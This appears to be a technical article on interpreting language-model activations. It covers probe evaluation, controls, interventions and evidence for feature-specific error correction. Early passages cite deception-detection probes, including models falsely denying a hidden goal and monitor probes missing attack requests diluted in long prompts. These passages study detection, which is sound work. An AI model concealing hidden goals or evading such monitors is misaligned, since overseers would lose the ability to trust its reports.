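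Across 2,000 probes trained with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens, the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the layer only 2.7%. On the dataset with the lowest score, instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the test results would have raised the average to 0.797. One set of instructions chosen in advance reached 0.721.

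The activations can still contain the information after a collapse. Training on each new dataset gave near-perfect scores, so the problem was the direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an extreme case. Truth probes trained only on examples where the model followed honest instructions scored near zero when it answered falsely, while probes trained on both honest and deceptive examples reached an AUROC of 1.000. When a model always answers truthfully, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained only on such examples can't distinguish the two.

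Trait directions can also work poorly in a new setting. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reused a sycophancy direction to distinguish advice that centred on disagreeing with the user from advice that contained no disagreement, and the AUROC was 0.57, little better than guessing.

A probe can fail just because the prompt is longer. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and then added large amounts of code to some of the test prompts. The simplest probe missed 99.1% of attack requests in these long prompts, compared with 13.7% in short ones, mostly because it averages its readings over all tokens. If 100 tokens have a reading of 1 and 900,000 have a reading of 0, the mean is about 0.0001.

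Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but gives interference more chances to cross the threshold. In the running example, an absent feature passes a threshold of 0.61 about once in 67 million readings. If readings were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 0.0015% in a text of 1,000 tokens and 1.3% in one of 900,000. Kramár and colleagues found the same trade-off when they took the maximum of a moving average. This reduced misses on long attack prompts to 1.7%, but it falsely flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.0% of short ones. A more complex probe, also trained without long prompts, took the maximum over windows of ten tokens and kept misses to 3.0% and false positives to 1.2% on long prompts.

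Probes can also transfer well. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts from 28 families of honest and dishonest conversations. They tested the probes on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had it. They removed the models' reasoning, so nothing in the text showed which denial was false. The best probe still separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold set on data like its training data, it detected 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 3%.

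That probe must have used something other than the wording. This was not possible in Zhang and colleagues' design, because they replayed other models' transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, and its activations depend only on what the transcripts contain. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe was a small neural network that combined information from many tokens and six layers, so its success doesn't show that a single projection would transfer as well.

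### Random directions, shuffled labels and an untrained model

Scoring a random direction shows how easy the two groups are to separate. In the running example, a random direction would typically have a cosine of 1/64 with the feature's direction and an AUROC of about 0.54, once the researcher had used training labels to decide which end means "present". If the texts also differed in topic and style, so that the groups' average activations were 10 apart instead of 1 with the same spread, a typical random direction would reach 0.84. A score of 0.9 for the chosen direction would then be only weak evidence that it reads the feature.

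The same control is useful for SAEs. Shi and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Running a procedure on shuffled labels shows how well it can score by luck. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can usually fit a few hundred randomly labelled texts perfectly, so its score on the training texts is uninformative. On held-out texts, the AUROC should average 0.5, but it will average more if the researcher tries many layers and reports only the best. With 50 test texts, half with each label, and 20 layers whose scores vary independently, the best layer would average about 0.65. To find the range of scores that luck can produce, the researcher should repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on many shuffles of the labels.

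An untrained model has the same architecture but random weights. Its activations still depend on the words in the text, so a probe may be able to recognise vocabulary from them. If the probe does nearly as well on the untrained model as on the trained one, the result is no evidence that the model learned the property during training. A classifier that only counts words is a similar control that takes less compute, and in AxBench one came within 0.03 of the best readouts.

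### Changing the activation

The last check is to change the activation and see what happens to the output. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that responded almost only to French text. They fixed such a neuron at zero and measured the model's loss, or how badly it predicted the next token. Loss on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Loss on other text barely changed.

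Both results suggest that the neuron does something specific to French, but it matters much less in the larger model. That model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, so others may carry the same information. A small effect from removing one direction is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the property.

Researchers can also check a readout by adding to the activation along its direction and observing how the model's behavior changes. When Lu and colleagues shifted activations away from the assistant end of their direction, the models became more willing to take on other identities. Keeping the projection within its normal range reduced harmful or bizarre responses without degrading the models' abilities. These results support using this projection to measure the model's character, which a high detection score alone would not do.

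An intervention also needs a control, such as an equally large change along a random direction, because any large enough change will disturb the output. Tiwari and colleagues found that removing features aligned with the probe flipped 6% of the answers, compared with 1% in the control, where they removed random features.

The direction the researcher changes also matters, because removing the component along a feature's readout direction can replace that feature with another. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the feature directions were w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.6, 0.8), and the exact readout for feature 1 was v_1 = (1, −0.75). Suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, so the activation is (1, 0). Removing the activation's component along v_1 leaves (0.36, 0.48), which is what feature 2 would produce at strength 0.6.

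To remove feature 1 without changing feature 2, whatever feature 2's strength, the researcher should read feature 1's strength with v_1 and subtract that strength times w_1. If an edit along a good readout direction has no effect, or a strange one, the researcher should repeat it along an estimate of the feature direction, such as the difference of means.

### From symptom to likely cause

Failures in these checks often have more than one possible cause, so the table also gives a test that helps to tell them apart:

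| Symptom | Likely cause | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| Many weak alarms | The threshold is too low for a rare feature, or a more common feature overlaps with the readout direction | Read the texts just above the threshold. A shared subject suggests an overlapping feature |
| Misses on rare combinations | Another feature lowers the reading, the training texts lacked the combination, or an SAE feature has absorbed part of this one | Add and remove the accompanying features one at a time |
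| Collapse on a new domain | The readout relied on something that accompanied the feature in training, or the pooling doesn't suit the new texts | Train a probe on the new domain. If it works, the old direction or pooling was at fault |
| Good detection with no causal effect | The model doesn't use the direction, other directions carry the same information, or the edit followed the readout direction instead of the feature direction | Edit along the feature direction, then along several related directions together |

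## Whether models themselves ignore small projections

A researcher who sets a threshold at 0.61 treats every smaller reading as noise. The model's later layers work from the same activations, with the same interference, so they may also need a way to discard small readings. If they have one, the researcher's threshold resembles something the model does and is not just a convenience.

### Why errors would build up

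Later layers combine stored features into new ones, such as "in French and about cooking". *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) analyses networks that do this in superposition with features of strength 0 or 1. Interference makes each layer's readings slightly wrong. These errors carry into the new features, so the next layer starts with larger errors. In a simple stack of layers, the errors can grow exponentially. If each layer multiplied them by 1.5, a typical error of 0.11 would exceed 0.5 after four layers.

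To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues place an error-correction layer after each layer that computes new features. It works in three steps:

1. Project the activation onto every feature direction.
2. Add each reading, with a random but fixed sign, to a small random set of neurons.
3. Round each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

A few ReLUs can round the projections. Between 0 and 1, the output stays at 0 until the input reaches one third, then rises linearly to 1 at two thirds. An input of 0.2 becomes 0, and inputs of 0.9 and 1.2 both become 1. The layer therefore removes small false readings, but also removes small differences in strength between present features.

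The correction works only if the incoming errors are small enough, and the limit on their size gets stricter as the number of features grows. Given the minimum interference described earlier, Borobia and colleagues calculate that this design is guaranteed to work only up to about d^1.5 features, ignoring factors that grow slowly with d. In 4,096 dimensions, that would be about 262,000 features.

However, the proof covers very wide layers with few active features. In the running example, with 50 of 100,000 features active, each neuron would add up the readings of about 220 features. Their combined error would be about 1.6, far too much for the rounding to remove. A trained network would need another method here, and Li and colleagues note that learned solutions need not work like the theoretical ones. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a different construction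 that eliminates the error and so works at any depth.

These constructions suggest an experiment that doesn't require knowing the mechanism. If a network corrects errors, a small change to an activation should hardly affect the output, while a large enough change should affect it sharply.

### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) tried this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model whose activations have 768 dimensions, and posted the results on the Alignment Forum. They ran ten-token passages of web text through the model and changed the last token's activation in an early layer. In one version, they rotated the activation towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed. They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

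For activations from real text, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and then it changed quickly. They called the flat region an activation plateau. As a control, they started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution and found no plateau.

The control matters because the KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the output, so its curve starts out flat even in a network with no error correction. Heimersheim and Mendel also measured the distance between the original and changed activations in a late layer, which doesn't have this problem.

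In the running example, a network that applies thresholds could tolerate a rotation of 40 degrees. The rotation lowers the average reading of a present feature from 1 to cos 40°, or about 0.77. The spread of absent readings stays at 0.11, because it depends only on the activation's length. With a threshold of 0.6, about 93% of present features would still pass, along with almost no absent ones. At 60 degrees, the average present reading would be 0.5, and only about 18% of present features would pass. As the angle grows, the output would therefore change little at first and then rapidly, mainly because the rotation weakens the features that were already there. Nobody knows the number or strengths of GPT-2's features, so this shows only that the explanation is plausible.

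### Are feature directions special?

Error correction should also make a model more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. A change spread over thousands of features adds only a little to each reading, while an equally large change along one feature's direction could push that feature past its threshold.

Heimersheim and Mendel tested whether models ignore small projections by moving a real activation towards either another real activation or a random one with matching statistics. The model's output changed sooner when they moved towards the real activation. They reasoned that two real activations differ in a few hundred features, so the change in the activation is concentrated on those features.

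Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Moving from one activation towards another adds the second and subtracts the first, so it weakens every feature in the original text. They replaced these directions with differences between two unrelated activations, and measured the effect at layer 6 over about two million tokens. Real and random activations then gave almost the same results, provided that they had the same covariance. Heimersheim later noted on the original post that he was less confident in its result about directions.

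Lee and Heimersheim also tested the decoder directions of SAE features that were absent from the text. These all changed the output more than uniformly random directions did. But so did the covariance-matched directions, and only some SAEs' features had larger effects than those. A uniformly random direction is therefore too weak a control, because much of it lies along directions in which real activations hardly vary. Features from SAEs with fewer active features per token had larger effects.

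In another study of GPT-2, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations out of SAE features. For each real activation, they replaced its active features with others and kept the strengths the same. One version used replacements that were about as common in text as the originals. The other version also copied how much the features overlapped with the strongest one. They then moved real activations, which had a typical length of 56, towards each kind of target and recorded where a late layer's activation changed fastest:

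| Target | Average distance moved |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
| SAE features with matched overlaps | 21.7 |
| SAE features matched only for how common they are | 24.8 |
| Random activation | 26.2 |

All four directions are computed by subtracting the original activation, so Lee and Heimersheim's objection applies here too. Some targets were also farther away than others, and part of the gap between the two SAE versions disappeared when Giglemiani and colleagues measured each movement relative to the distance to its target.

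Their second experiment is more relevant to thresholds. They moved from each kind of activation towards random activations. Real activations had the longest plateaus, and SAE-built activations came closer to matching them when they copied the overlaps. The SAE's reconstruction error explained very little of the difference.

If the model applied a separate threshold to each feature, it should tolerate noise around any activation containing suitable features, even in combinations that never occur in text. The shorter plateaus suggest either that the SAE's features are not the ones the model uses, or that error correction depends on which features occur together.

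### A test for feature-specific error correction

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) compared feature directions with mixtures of the same directions. This is a fairer test than comparing them with random directions, because a mixture of two directions that matter should also matter. If the model has a threshold for each feature, splitting a change between two features should make it less effective, since neither feature's reading rises as far.

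They rotated activations at layer 2 and measured the change in the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short passages. For each pair of directions, they found how far they had to rotate the activation to produce a fixed response, first along each direction alone and then along a range of mixtures. They summarised the results with an exponent p:

(a_1/s_1)^p + (a_2/s_2)^p = 1

Here a_1 and a_2 are the sizes of the change along the two directions when the response reaches the fixed level, and s_1 and s_2 are the sizes needed to reach that level along each direction alone.

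When p is 2, the formula is Pythagoras's theorem, so only the total size of the change matters once the two directions are on the same scale. If p is above 2, a change that mixes the two directions has to be larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect. An equal mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large, a factor that approaches 1.41 as p grows and the two directions' thresholds become independent.

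A response that depends on squared projections can give different weights to only d independent directions. Features in superposition outnumber those directions, so the response can't single out all of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore took an exponent above 2 as the sign of feature-specific error correction.

They tested three kinds of candidate feature direction in Gemma-2-9B:

- Contrastive directions were differences of means from at least 30 matched pairs of prompts. The 33 concepts included gender, wealth, French and Python.
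- SAE directions came from the 33 SAE features that were most active on a sample of web text.
- MELBO directions came from a search for the directions that most change a later layer, which needs no labels.

The controls were uniformly random directions, the directions along which activations vary most (found by principal component analysis, or PCA), and averages of differences between randomly paired activations. The last control is the strictest, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built it like a contrastive direction but without a shared concept. The final column below converts the median exponent into the extra size that an equal mixture needs:

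| Directions | Mean exponent (95% interval) | Median | Extra size for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

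The contrastive and SAE directions are clearly above the controls, while the interval for MELBO overlaps with that of the controls. The contrastive result held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. It also held with different layers, texts and ways of measuring the response.

But the effect is small. An equal mixture of two contrastive directions needs to be only about 5% larger than a change along one of them, whereas independent thresholds would require it to be 41% larger.

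Inaccurate directions may explain part of this gap. The exponent fell steadily towards 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones. In a small artificial network with known features, the true directions had exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6. The values for language models could therefore reflect a stronger effect along the true directions. However, even an exponent of 3.4 corresponds to only 15% extra size, and the artificial network was very different from a language model.

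### Other explanations for the plateaus

A commenter on the original forum post argued that the GPT-2 results would follow if the model behaved correctly and represented features linearly, even without superposition. Heimersheim replied that some kind of error correction still seemed necessary, though not necessarily the kind in the theory. The post also says that its plateau result may only mean "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". The artificial starting points were unlike the model's usual activations, and any unusual activations might lack a plateau. Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus "weak evidence" for error correction.

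Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest two other explanations of what the model is doing. Training may have made it robust to small changes in general, for reasons unrelated to interference. Alternatively, ordinary activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the layer, and later layers may push nearby points back onto that surface without treating any fixed direction as a feature. Neither explanation removes the difference between candidate features and controls.

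Normalisation layers are another possible influence. Adding a vector to an activation usually makes it longer, and the next normalisation then shrinks the original features. Rotating the activation at a fixed length avoids this initial shrinkage, and the exponents stayed above 2 with either method. Normalisation also applies to both real and artificial activations, so it would not by itself explain why only the real ones had clear plateaus.

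These results need independent replication. Heimersheim co-wrote all four experimental studies, the first of which is a forum post and the latest a preprint.

### From a plateau to a feature's threshold

A plateau along random directions is evidence that a model suppresses some noise, but a researcher can't work out from it, or from the exponent, where to set the threshold for "in French". Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose the cutoff themselves. They defined the end of each plateau as the point where the response reached half the maximum for the less responsive direction in the pair. They had first tried one cutoff for all directions, but the most responsive direction had up to 70 times the effect of the least responsive one when they measured the output with KL divergence. If models have thresholds, the thresholds probably differ between features.

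The model may also not use the direction. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise combination of a sparse set of features linearly readable. A probe for "in French and about cooking" could therefore succeed even if computing that combination had never been useful in training. A high exponent doesn't prove that the model uses a direction, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

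A more direct test is to take texts without the feature, add its estimated direction at increasing strengths, and record the strength at which the output starts to change. Repeating this with covariance-matched directions and mixtures of known features would provide a comparison. If the output starts to change at 0.3, a threshold of 0.61 will miss cases that affect the model. If it doesn't change until 0.9, some readings that pass the threshold may have no effect on the output.
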